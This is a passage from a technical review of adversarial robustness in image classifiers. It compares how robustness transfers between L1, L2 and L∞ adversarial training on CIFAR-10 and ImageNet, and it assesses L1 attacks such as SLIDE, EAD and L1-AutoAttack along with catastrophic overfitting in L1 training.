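The claim mostly holds up. In the five pairs, the L2-trained network leads in L2 by 5.9 to 27.7 points. In L∞ it is slightly ahead in the three pairs with the smallest budgets, but 3.0 points behind in the fourth and 8.7 points behind in the fifth, which is more than a slight deficit. It also has lower clean accuracy in every pair, by 0.3 points at the smallest budget and 6.2 at the largest. Part of the extra robustness therefore comes with a loss of clean accuracy, which a comparison of accuracies under attack leaves out.

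The results are also limited to one architecture. The attacks are targeted, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that count any wrong answer as a success, so these accuracies can't be compared with most later ones. The L1 attack is also weak. It uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which avoids having to project back onto the part of the L1 ball where pixel values are valid. At each step, it finds the best perturbation for the current gradient by pushing the values with the largest gradients to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out, then averages the result with the earlier steps. Tramèr and Boneh found that their own L1 attack did far better on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They attribute the difference to the averaging, since the tenth step counts for only a tenth of the total and a bad start is hard to correct. The L1 accuracies in the grid are therefore probably too high. The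 comparison between L2 and L∞ training would still hold unless the attack is especially weak on L2-trained networks.

### The training budget

How much L2 robustness a model gains from L∞ training depends heavily on the training budget. In the table, the L2 score rises from 54.2 at a budget of 1/255 to 73.6 at 4/255, then falls to 41.9 at 32/255, which is lower than at the smallest budget. The L∞ score keeps rising until 16/255. A researcher who tested only in L∞ would therefore conclude that 16/255 is the best budget, and would lose 13.6 points of L2 score compared with 4/255.

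Some of the fall occurs because training at large budgets makes a network less accurate in general, even on clean images. But between 4/255 and 32/255 the L2 score drops by more than two fifths, while clean accuracy drops by only about a sixth. Kang and colleagues suggest that at large budgets the network fits L∞ perturbations at the expense of everything else. Their average over six other attacks (L1 and five from outside the Lp family) follows the same pattern, peaking at 42.3 for a training budget of 4/255 and falling to 31.8 at 32/255.

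With L2 training, by contrast, the L∞ score rises with every increase in the L2 budget, although the last doubling adds less than a point and lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 points.

### The test budget

Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in L∞ (half the later standard) and 2000/255 ≈ 7.8 in L1 (about two thirds of the later standard) in their CIFAR-10 experiment. They used the same wide residual network as Mądry and colleagues, tested it on 1,000 images, and left out L2. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

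| Network | Clean | L∞ = 4/255 | L1 = 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞-trained | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1-trained | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both norms, average loss | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both norms, worst attack | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Robustness carries over much better from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1. The L1-trained network has three quarters of the L∞-trained network's accuracy under L∞ attack, while the L∞-trained network has only a quarter of the L1-trained network's accuracy under L1 attack. Against the union of the attacks, the L1-trained network is only eight points behind the better of the two networks trained on both norms, although its training included no L∞ attacks. Its union accuracy is close to its L∞ accuracy because nearly every image it classifies correctly under L∞ attack is also classified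 correctly under L1 attack.

Choosing 4/255 makes the transfer from L1 to L∞ look stronger than a larger budget would. With an L∞ test budget of zero, both networks score their clean accuracy, 92.0% and 90.8%, so transfer looks almost perfect. As the budget grows, the gap widens because the L∞-trained network, having trained on perturbations of that size, keeps more of its accuracy. At a very large budget, both networks fail on every image and the gap closes again. The gap of 17.6 percentage points at 4/255 therefore describes transfer only at that budget.

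Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 published CIFAR-10 networks. At the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the L1-trained network kept 35.5% accuracy, while all but one of the twelve L∞-trained networks kept between 51% and 68%. The networks differ in architecture and training data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but transfer from L1 to L∞ clearly looks weaker at 8/255 than in the 2019 results.

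An L1 ball of radius 7.8 contains an L∞ ball of radius only 0.65/255, about a sixth of the budget that Tramèr and Boneh tested, so containment explains little of the 53.4%. Most of that robustness is transfer beyond what the training ball implies. The small test budget affects only how impressive the result looks next to the reference.

### The ratio between the norms

Even with sensible ranges in both norms, a study that trains one network per norm has to choose which budgets to pair, and that choice can determine which network scores higher. In the follow-up's table, the network trained in L∞ at 4/255 scores 72.1 in L∞ and 73.6 in L2. Kang and colleagues pair it with the network trained in L2 at 4.7, which scores higher in both norms (72.9 and 82.0), but the network trained at the next smaller L2 budget, 2.4, scores lower in both (61.9 and 71.6). The smaller budget is also much closer to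 current practice on ImageNet, where an L∞ budget of 4/255 is usually paired with an L2 budget of 2 or 3.

This doesn't contradict the claim that L2 training is weakly better, since that claim only requires some L2 budget to work. But testing only the second pair of networks would have led to the opposite conclusion. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) did reach that opposite conclusion in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, using small CIFAR-10 networks trained with a mixture of adversarial training and a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the data. Training in L∞ at 2/255 gave better robustness in both norms than training in L2 at 0.1.

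An L2 ball of radius 0.1 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.46/255 on CIFAR-10, so the L2 training covered 23% of the L∞ budget, compared with 77% in Kang's pairs. This probably contributed to the difference but can't fully explain it, because the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ give a similar figure, 29%, and Croce and Hein's L2-trained network still beats their L∞-trained one in L2 at those budgets. Risse's networks were also much smaller, with two convolutional layers, and were trained with a different method.

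No single ratio converts budgets between norms for every classifier. Risse and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's accuracy falls with the budget along a curve of the same shape in every Lp norm, so changing the norm only rescales the budget axis. Budgets can therefore be converted exactly for any one linear classifier, but another may need a different ratio, and for deep networks the shape of the curve can change.

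### Whole curves instead of single budgets

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy at every test budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this as a way to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of a threshold and a norm. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong. In terms of robust accuracy, the curve is

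ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

It starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall. The usual robust accuracy is its height at one value of ε.

Risse and colleagues show that the choice of budget can change which defence looks best. On CIFAR-10, their network trained with ordinary adversarial training kept 62% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255, the highest of four defended networks. It fell to third at 4/255, with 32%, and to last at 8/255, with 8%. A network trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss rose from third to first over the same budgets, with 57%, 43% and 27%. All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers use. Yet of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve gave results for a single budget and only five examined budgets extensively. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the usual budgets.

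To trace a curve with PGD, the attack must be run again at each budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, so one run per image gives an estimate of d(x), and these estimates give the whole curve. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Boundary Attack work this way, and Schott's median perturbations for MNIST are points on such curves.

Scionis and colleagues convert PGD into a minimum-norm attack by letting the budget change during the run. The attack first uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Whenever a step produces a misclassified image, the attack shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest perturbation that has worked so far; otherwise it enlarges the budget. The perturbations it finds may not be the smallest, so the estimated curve is an upper bound. The researchers tighten this bound by combining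 several such attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image.

With up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual budgets in 62 of 90 cases (30 networks in three norms). They did best in L2 (29 of 30) and worst in L∞ (13 of 30).

Scionis and colleagues compare whole curves by the area under each one. This area equals the average of d(x) over the test images, because an image with d(x) = 0.7 adds to the height of the curve until ε reaches 0.7 and adds nothing afterwards. They divide the area by that of a hypothetical network that is as robust on each image as the best network in their collection for that image, which gives an index from 0 to 100.

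Their collection includes two ResNet-18 networks from the same source, one L∞-trained and one L2-trained. These allow a fairly clean test of how much the usual budgets distort the picture:

| Measure | L∞-trained | L2-trained | L∞-trained as a share of L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 accuracy at 0.5 (%) | 65.3 | 77.1 | 85% |
| L2 index, whole curve | 56.4 | 82.0 | 69% |
| L1 accuracy at 12 (%) | 4.4 | 43.6 | 10% |
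| L1 index, whole curve | 24.2 | 64.1 | 38% |
| L∞ accuracy at 8/255 (%) | 57.4 | 44.0 | 130% |
| L∞ index, whole curve | 70.7 | 54.5 | 130% |

In L∞, a single budget and the whole curve give the same comparison between the networks. In L2, the L∞-trained network looks better at the usual budget of 0.5 than over the whole curve. It keeps 85% of the L2-trained network's accuracy at that budget, but the average perturbation needed to fool it is only 69% as large. In L1, it looks worse at the usual budget of 12, where it has almost no accuracy left, although the average perturbation needed to fool it is over a third as large as for the L2-trained network. L1 is its weak point on either measure, but the 4.4% figure at 12 makes the weakness look nearly total.

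The effect of the L2 budget is clearer in another pair of networks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a strong L∞-trained network keeps 70.3% accuracy, while the network that Maini and colleagues trained on all three norms keeps 58.9%. At larger L2 budgets the order reverses, and the two end up with almost equal indices, 59.5 and 60.4. Across the L2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

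Even with curves, an upper limit on perturbation size like Kang's is still useful, because the average of d(x) gives weight to images that resist very large perturbations, including sizes at which a person might no longer recognise the object. All the attacks in Scionis's collection rely on gradients, so gradient masking would raise the whole curve.

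## Measuring L1 robustness properly

L1 accuracies published before 2021 are generally too high, often by a large margin for networks trained in another norm. Strong L1 attacks took longer to develop than strong L2 and L∞ attacks, and L1 training often produced networks that resisted only the attack used in training. Both problems distort tables that show how robustness transfers between norms.

### From one value per step to many

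The steepest L1 step changes only one value, and no value can change by more than 1, so an attack needs at least twelve such steps to reach the CIFAR-10 limit of 12. In practice it needs more, because few values can change by the full 1. But attacks used in training usually take only about ten steps.

EAD, which Sharma and Chen ran against the MNIST network, avoids this problem by looking for a small perturbation instead of working to a fixed budget. The researcher then discards any result that exceeds the budget. The attack has to search for how much weight to give to fooling the network, and each of the nine default rounds of this search is a complete attack. Croce and Hein timed EAD at 105 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 iterations per round, compared with about 25 seconds for 100 iterations of a PGD-type attack. EAD is too slow for adversarial training, which needs new perturbations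 for every batch of images.

Tramèr and Boneh designed their L1 attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), to be fast enough for training. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image.
2. Keep the entries whose absolute value is at or above a chosen percentile, and replace each by its sign. Set all other entries to zero.
3. Skip any value that is already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it out of range.
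4. Divide the resulting vector by its L1 norm, multiply it by the step size and add it to the perturbation.
5. Project the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

When set to the 99th percentile, SLIDE changes about 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values per step. At the step size that Croce and Hein used for a budget of 12, each changed value moves by about 0.1. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, SLIDE was about as strong as EAD. Each attack left their L1-trained CIFAR-10 network with 66.6% accuracy, and SLIDE was 1.8 points weaker than EAD on the L∞-trained network.

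SLIDE's percentile is a weak point because no single setting suits every network. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, changing between 0.1% and 10% of the values per step. Changing 1% worked best on eight networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A poor choice can make a network look much more robust than it is. One L2-trained network kept 35.1% accuracy when SLIDE changed 1% of the values and 67.4% when it changed 10%.

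### Pixels must stay between 0 and 1

The bigger flaw in SLIDE, and in the L1 attack of Maini and colleagues, was that they first projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the image to the box [0, 1]^d of valid pixel values, which leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused. The real threat model is the intersection of the ball and the box.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 and the attack pushes it up by 0.5. The projection counts the full 0.5 against the budget. Clipping then sets the pixel to 1.0, so it has moved by only 0.1, and the other 0.4 of the budget is lost.

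Clipping after projecting onto the L1 ball can leave unused budget that the attack could have applied to another pixel. For example, if an attack with a budget of 0.5 tries to raise two pixels, with values 0.9 and 0.2, by 0.5 each, projecting onto the ball reduces each change to 0.25. Clipping to [0, 1] then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the total is only 0.35. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the valid pixel range gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget.

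For the general case, let aᵢ be the size of the change the attack wants at value i, and γᵢ the room left before that value reaches 0 or 1. The exact projection makes a change of size

wᵢ = max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, γᵢ))

in the same direction. If the changes already fit the budget once each is capped at γᵢ, then λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the wᵢ add up to ε. In the two-pixel example λ is 0.1. Croce and Hein show that sorting the values is enough to find λ, so the exact projection takes essentially no longer than the projection onto the ball alone.

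They also prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger L1 perturbation than the exact projection, and often gives a smaller one. In a simulation with random images and gradients, steps that changed fewer than 50 values ended up far inside the ball after clipping, while the exact projection kept them on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, so large parts of the threat model were hard for it to reach. Switching to the exact projection, with no other change, made it slightly stronger.

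The box also changes the steepest step. The best first step within it is to push values all the way to 0 or 1, largest gradient first, until the budget runs out. For random pixel values and a budget of 12, this changes about 25 values on average, while the steepest step for the L1 ball alone changes one. SLIDE was designed to change many values for speed, and this result partly justifies that choice. The Frank-Wolfe attack of Kang and colleagues already used the correct step.

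### L1-APGD and L1-AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adjusts how many values each step changes. The first steps each change a fifth of all values, about 614 on CIFAR-10, which lets the attack explore quickly. After every 4% of the iterations, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the next steps to change two thirds of that number. By the end, the steps change about 24 values on average, close to the 25 that the theory predicts.

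The step size starts at the full budget. If the number of values changed per step has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step size to the full budget and restarts from the best perturbation found.

A second version of the attack runs the first 30% of its iterations at three times the perturbation budget, the next 30% at twice the budget and the last 40% at the budget itself. The most harmful perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the L1 ball, which take many steps to reach from inside. These perturbations are well inside a larger ball, so the attack can find a promising region there and then project back onto the smaller one.

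On the two networks for which Croce and Hein plotted the attacks' progress, L1-APGD did better in 25 steps than SLIDE or Maini's attack did in 100.

L1-AutoAttack has the same four parts as the L2 and L∞ versions. It first runs L1-APGD five times with each of the two losses, for 100 iterations each time. It then runs the L1 form of FAB and a new L1 form of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps any change that helps the attack. The old method of clipping worked badly in L1, so the new form triples the size of each candidate perturbation and then applies the exact projection, which concentrates the change on fewer values.

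Previously, the usual gradient-free check in L1 was the Pointwise Attack, an L0 method. Square Attack was stronger on all twelve networks, often by a wide margin. One L2-trained network kept 70.5% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack and 50.3% under Square Attack. A 2020 defence already known to mask gradients kept 75.0% accuracy under ALMA, a recent gradient attack, but 20.2% under Square Attack and 16.9% under the full ensemble.

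### Earlier claims under the new test

For five of the networks, Croce and Hein could compare L1-AutoAttack with a published L1 accuracy. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained one of these networks on all three norms, and Maini and colleagues trained two. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) and Xu and Yang (2020) each trained one by combining L∞ training with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. The accuracies below are percentages at a budget of 12.

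| Network | Training norm | Published | L1-AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang | All three | 55.0 | 51.9 | 3.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, average loss | All three | 54.0 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
| Maini and colleagues, worst norm at each step | All three | 53.0 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 59.6 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| Kim, Tack and Hwang (retrained) | L∞ | 81.2 | 15.1 | 66.1 |

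The networks whose training included L1 attacks lost between 3 and 7 points. The other two claims, of transfer from L∞ to L1, collapsed. The last row is less certain because the original network was not available. Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code and matched the original's robust accuracy but not its clean accuracy. A difference in training is unlikely to explain a 66-point drop, though.

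The third row also casts doubt on the 47.0% union robustness that Maini and colleagues reported for that network, since its L1 accuracy alone is now 46.5%. The half-point difference is within sampling error for 1,000 images, but L∞ attacks will probably fool the network on some images that L1 attacks don't, so the true union figure is likely even lower.

Published figures also depend on the settings used in each paper. A fairer comparison runs all the attacks on the same networks. Croce and Hein did this with eleven networks, not counting the one known to mask gradients. The next table shows how many percentage points each older attack overestimated accuracy by, relative to L1-AutoAttack. EAD ran for 1,000 iterations in each of nine rounds, and SLIDE ran for 100 iterations from each of ten starting points.

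| Training norm | Networks | EAD | SLIDE | Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| All three | 3 | 2.6 to 3.6 | 3.2 to 5.5 | 21.2 to 30.6 |
| L2 | 3 | 9.5 to 15.0 | 3.7 to 10.5 | 42.2 to 46.5 |
| L∞ | 4 | 7.6 to 17.9 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 39.8 to 52.7 |

EAD and the Pointwise Attack overestimate L1 robustness far more on networks without L1 training than on L1-trained ones. This is largely because a weak attack overestimates robustness only when it fails on images that a strong attack would break, and networks trained in other norms have many more such images. Of every 100 test images, the L1-trained network classifies about 27 correctly when clean but incorrectly under L1-AutoAttack, compared with 84 for one of the L∞-trained networks.

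A weak L1 attack therefore raises the transfer figure more than the reference. Under the Pointwise Attack alone, that L∞-trained network would have 57.6% accuracy, or 72% of the L1-trained network's accuracy. Under L1-AutoAttack, its accuracy is less than a tenth of the L1-trained network's. SLIDE overestimates accuracy by a similar number of percentage points for most networks, but an error of four points can nearly double an accuracy of 5%.

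### Why L1 training fails

For years there was no strong L1-trained reference network because L1 training kept failing. Maini's L1-trained network, for example, had 7.9% robust accuracy at the perturbation budget used in its training. Croce and Hein cite another L1-trained network whose accuracy more than halved when its makers tested it with a stronger attack than the L1 PGD used in training.

The usual cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists the attack used in training but suddenly loses robustness to stronger ones. Researchers first saw it in L∞ training with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) report in *Make Some Noise* that adding random noise before the step seemed to fix the problem until others found that it returned at larger perturbation budgets.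 They instead add stronger noise and do not clip the result back to the budget.

Catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly with single-step attacks in L∞, but in L1 it also occurs with ten-step attacks. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on ten-step SLIDE, changing 1% of the values per step, with an L1 budget of 12. The network at first resisted both SLIDE and 100-step L1-APGD. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, but its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high on both training and test images, so monitoring only SLIDE would have missed the failure.

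Tramèr and Boneh reported the same problem in a footnote two years earlier. Their network overfitted with a fixed percentile, so they drew the percentile at random between 80 and 99.5 for every attack and raised the number of steps from ten to twenty. Croce and Hein suspect that standard L1 attacks produce perturbations that all change a similar number of values, so training never covers the rest of the threat model. Changing 5% of the values instead of 1% also prevented the collapse, but SLIDE is a weaker attack at that setting, and the final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD, which adapts the number of changed values to each image, gave 60.3% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack and 87.1% clean accuracy. Croce and Hein do not establish exactly why L1-APGD avoids the collapse.

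In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against $l_1$ Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) confirm that L1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than L2 or L∞ training. They attribute this to attack steps that change only the input values with the largest gradients. These steps strongly favour sparse perturbations, so the network learns to resist those but becomes vulnerable to attacks that spread the same budget over more values.

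Their single-step method, Fast-EG-L1, borrows its step from L2 and keeps the L1 projection:

δ ← Π(δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂)

Here Π is the projection onto the L1 ball and α is √ε, about 3.5 for a budget of 12. The L2 step changes every value, but the projection reduces all the changes by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero. The number of changed values depends on how concentrated the gradient is, so it varies from image to image without any setting to tune.

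Jiang and colleagues compare the method with others that use a single step or similarly little compute, and with multi-step training on AutoPGD. They measure accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L1 budget of 12.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, several steps | 55.8 | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.3 | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.4 | 1.01 |
| ATTA | 46.6 | 0.67 |
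| N-FGSM (the method of de Jorge and colleagues) | 44.2 | 0.65 |
| Grad-Align | 36.4 | 1.52 |
| FGSM with a random start | 36.3 | 0.76 |
| AdaAT | 31.8 | 0.88 |

Fast-EG-L1 takes about a quarter of the time of multi-step training but scores 5.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 6, the gap is 4.2 points. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with a budget of 72, Fast-EG-L1 reaches 46.7%, about a point more than NuAT.

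The method depends on training with twice the test budget. When Jiang and colleagues trained at the test budget of 12, robust accuracy was only 38.2%, compared with 50.3% at 24. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 69.7% instead of 76.1%, so the larger budget improved both.

Work from 2025 extends the study of cheap training to other norms. In L0, reducing the number of attack steps from 20 to one lowered robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% in one of the methods tested in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). For L∞ training, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step of FGSM with a step from another Lp norm. The steepest step in a general Lp norm moves value i in proportion to

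sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

This gives the L2 step when p = 2. It approaches the sign step as p grows, and the L1 step, which changes only one value, as p falls towards 1.

The modified step reached 49.6% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods in its comparison, and required 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM training. With the ordinary FGSM step and everything else unchanged, one of three training runs showed catastrophic overfitting. The other two reached 49.3%, with clean accuracy about three points lower than with the modified step. One failure in three runs is weak evidence, and L∞ results are a poor guide to how robust such a network would be in L1. Still, Fast-EG-L1 and the modified FGSM step both use the relative sizes of the gradient entries, which FGSM and SLIDE discard once they have chosen the values to change.

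### Which L1 columns to trust

L1 robust accuracy measured with L1-AutoAttack is reliable to within about a percentage point by present standards. Croce and Hein compared it with the combined worst case of five older attacks, which had more than twice the computing budget. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 12, the older attacks never gave a robust accuracy more than 0.7 points lower. The minimum-norm ensembles of Scionis and colleagues matched or beat AutoAttack on 20 of 30 networks in L1, so there is still some room for stronger attacks. Results from those ensembles should be similarly reliable.

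L1 accuracies measured with SLIDE, EAD, the Pointwise Attack or Kang's Frank-Wolfe attack are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and they are loosest for networks trained in another norm. On CIFAR-10, an L1 accuracy from the Pointwise Attack alone is close to useless.

Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 figures are more reliable than most from 2019, because they counted an image as robust only if it survived SLIDE, EAD and the Pointwise Attack. In Croce and Hein's tests at a budget of 8, close to Tramèr and Boneh's 7.8, SLIDE overestimated the accuracy of the L1-trained network by 2.3 points and that of an L∞-trained network by 7.1, while EAD overestimated them by 1.0 and 12.8. Tramèr and Boneh's 16.4% for their L∞-trained network is therefore probably several points too high, and their 66.2% for their L1-trained network is probably closer to the truth. A stronger attack would most likely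 widen the gap between the two. Their L1-trained network also shows no sign of catastrophic overfitting, since EAD, which was not used in its training, reduced its accuracy no further than SLIDE did.

How robust an L2-trained network looks against L1 attacks also depends on which L1-trained network it is compared with. A small L2-trained PreAct ResNet-18 keeps 24.0% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12. That is 40% of the accuracy of Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, which has the same architecture, 48% of the accuracy that Fast-EG-L1 reached, and three times the accuracy of Maini's failed L1-trained network.

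## CIFAR-10: which directions of transfer are strong

Strong attacks in all three norms make it possible to compare every direction of transfer, as Croce and Hein did on CIFAR-10 in their 2022 study. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 from random weights three times in each norm, using the usual budgets for both training and testing. For testing, they ran only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which their earlier work had found accurate enough for adversarially trained networks. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three runs, except those for the undefended network, which come from a separate experiment.

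| Training norm | Clean | L∞ = 8/255 | L2 = 0.5 | L1 = 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The floor is zero in every norm, so all the robustness outside the training norm is transfer. The next table compares each transfer accuracy with the reference accuracy, which is that of the network trained in the tested norm. It also covers a WideResNet-28-10, a much wider network that Croce and Hein trained in the same three norms. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, then the share of the reference accuracy that remains.

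| Direction | PreAct ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | 3.8 (94%) | 5.8 (92%) |
| L∞ to L2 | 9.0 (87%) | 11.2 (84%) |
| L2 to L∞ | 20.8 (57%) | 16.1 (69%) |
| L1 to L∞ | 26.0 (46%) | 21.3 (59%) |
| L2 to L1 | 34.2 (43%) | 25.5 (59%) |
| L∞ to L1 | 53.2 (11%) | 52.5 (15%) |

### Transfer to L2

The two strongest transfers are both to L2. The L2-trained network is still the most accurate under L2 attacks, partly because it is also the most accurate on clean images. L2 attacks lower its accuracy by 20.2 points from the clean level, compared with 21.0 for the L1-trained network and 24.3 for the L∞-trained one. By that measure, L1 training protects against L2 attacks almost as well as L2 training does.

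An L2 budget of 0.5 is fairly mild, though, which makes transfer look better. The L2-trained network keeps 77% of its clean accuracy at that budget, while the L∞-trained network keeps only 57% of its clean accuracy under L∞ attacks. The L∞-trained network probably falls further behind the L2-trained one at larger L2 budgets, as it did in the whole-curve comparison by Scionis and colleagues. Results at a single L2 budget can't show whether the L1-trained network would also fall behind.

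### Between L∞ and L1

Croce and Hein write that L∞ and L1 training give no particular robustness in each other's norm, which they find reasonable because the two attacks produce very different perturbations. This description fits L∞ training, which gives about a tenth of the reference accuracy in L1, much better than it fits L1 training, which gives nearly half of the reference accuracy in L∞.

Both shares depend on the test budget. The 46% would be higher at Tramèr and Boneh's L∞ budget of 4/255, and a smaller L1 budget would raise the 6.3%. The difference between the two directions is large at the usual budgets, but a small enough L1 budget and a large enough L∞ budget would reverse it.

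The L2-trained network is in between, with 27.3% in L∞ and 25.3% in L1. Croce and Hein tried only one L2 training budget, 0.5, and a larger one might raise both figures. In Kang's ImageNet experiments, larger L2 budgets gave more L∞ robustness.

### Which training norm loses least elsewhere

L1 training transfers better to the other norms than L∞ training does. The L1-trained network falls 26.0 points short of the L∞-trained network in L∞ and 3.8 points short of the L2-trained network in L2. The L∞-trained network falls 53.2 points short of the L1-trained network in L1 and 9.0 points short of the L2-trained network in L2. Averaged over the three norms, the L1-trained network scores 48.8%, the L2-trained one 40.5% and the L∞-trained one 38.0%.

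These averages mix budgets that may not be equally hard. The L2 column avoids this problem because both networks face the same attack, and the L1-trained network leads the L∞-trained one by 5.2 points. That lead still depends on the training budgets, and Kang's results suggest that a smaller L∞ training budget might narrow it.

The ranking is different for union robustness. The L1-trained network has a union accuracy of 22.1% and the L2-trained network 20.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the WideResNet, L2 training is slightly ahead, with 31.3% against 30.7% for L1 training. The L1-trained network's union accuracy equals its L∞ accuracy, so nearly every image that survives L∞ attacks also survives the others. The L2-trained network's union accuracy is below all three of its separate accuracies. Some of its images survive L∞ attacks but not L1 attacks, while others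 survive L1 attacks but not L∞ attacks.

### Results from other laboratories

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies how to update a defended network when new attacks appear. Its starting points include L∞-trained and L2-trained WideResNet-28-10 networks. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines the weights of networks trained on separate tasks, using ordinary L∞-trained networks as baselines. Both studies use the same L∞ and L2 budgets as Croce and Hein. Wang and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack, while the figures from Dai and colleagues in this table come from two of its attacks.

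| Study and network | L∞-trained, tested in L∞ | L∞-trained, tested in L2 | L2-trained, tested in L∞ | L2-trained, tested in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Croce and Hein, WideResNet-28-10 | 52.0 | 59.7 | 35.9 | 70.9 |
| Dai and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 51.0 | 59.4 | 29.4 | 70.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 44.4 | 57.0 | – | – |
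| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | 46.1 | 54.0 | – | – |

Robustness transfers well from L∞ to L2. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, the L∞-trained network reaches 85% of the L2-trained network's accuracy against L2 attacks. Croce and Hein's corresponding figures are 84% and 87%. Using the full AutoAttack hardly changes the results for L2 training, with accuracies of 69.7% in L2 and 28.4% in L∞.

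Transfer from L2 to L∞ is less consistent. On the same architecture, Croce and Hein measured 35.9% and Dai and colleagues measured 29.4%. Croce and Hein trained their WideResNet for only 30 epochs (passes through the training images) with TRADES, a loss that also rewards keeping predictions stable under attack. Dai and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs. Their result is 58% of the reference, almost the same share as Croce and Hein's small network reached, also with ordinary adversarial training. The better L∞ transfer of Croce and Hein's WideResNet is therefore probably due more to its training recipe than to its size.

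The baselines in *Generalist++* are harder to interpret because there is no L2-trained network to compare them with, and borrowing one from another study is risky. When Wang and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 with one of Croce and Hein's multi-norm methods, it scored 35.0% in L∞ and 55.7% in L2, compared with 43.0% and 66.4% in the original study. That difference is as large as the gap between L∞ and L2 training. Their "Union" column is actually the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. It lists 50.7% for the ResNet-18 baseline, whose true union robustness can't exceed 44.4%.

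Neither study tests L1, but Scionis and colleagues do. Their L∞-trained ResNet-18 did about as badly against L1 as the one here. Their L2-trained network kept 43.6%, far above the 25.3% here, so the figure for transfer from L2 to L1 is the least settled of these. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated test of ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, also reports that L1 is the weakest norm for L∞-trained models. On average, accuracy in a model's worst norm is 23.5 points below its L∞ accuracy. The corresponding drop for Croce and Hein's small L∞-trained network is 41.8 points. Differences in budgets, attacks or the choice of models could explain the gap.

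### What one network can reach

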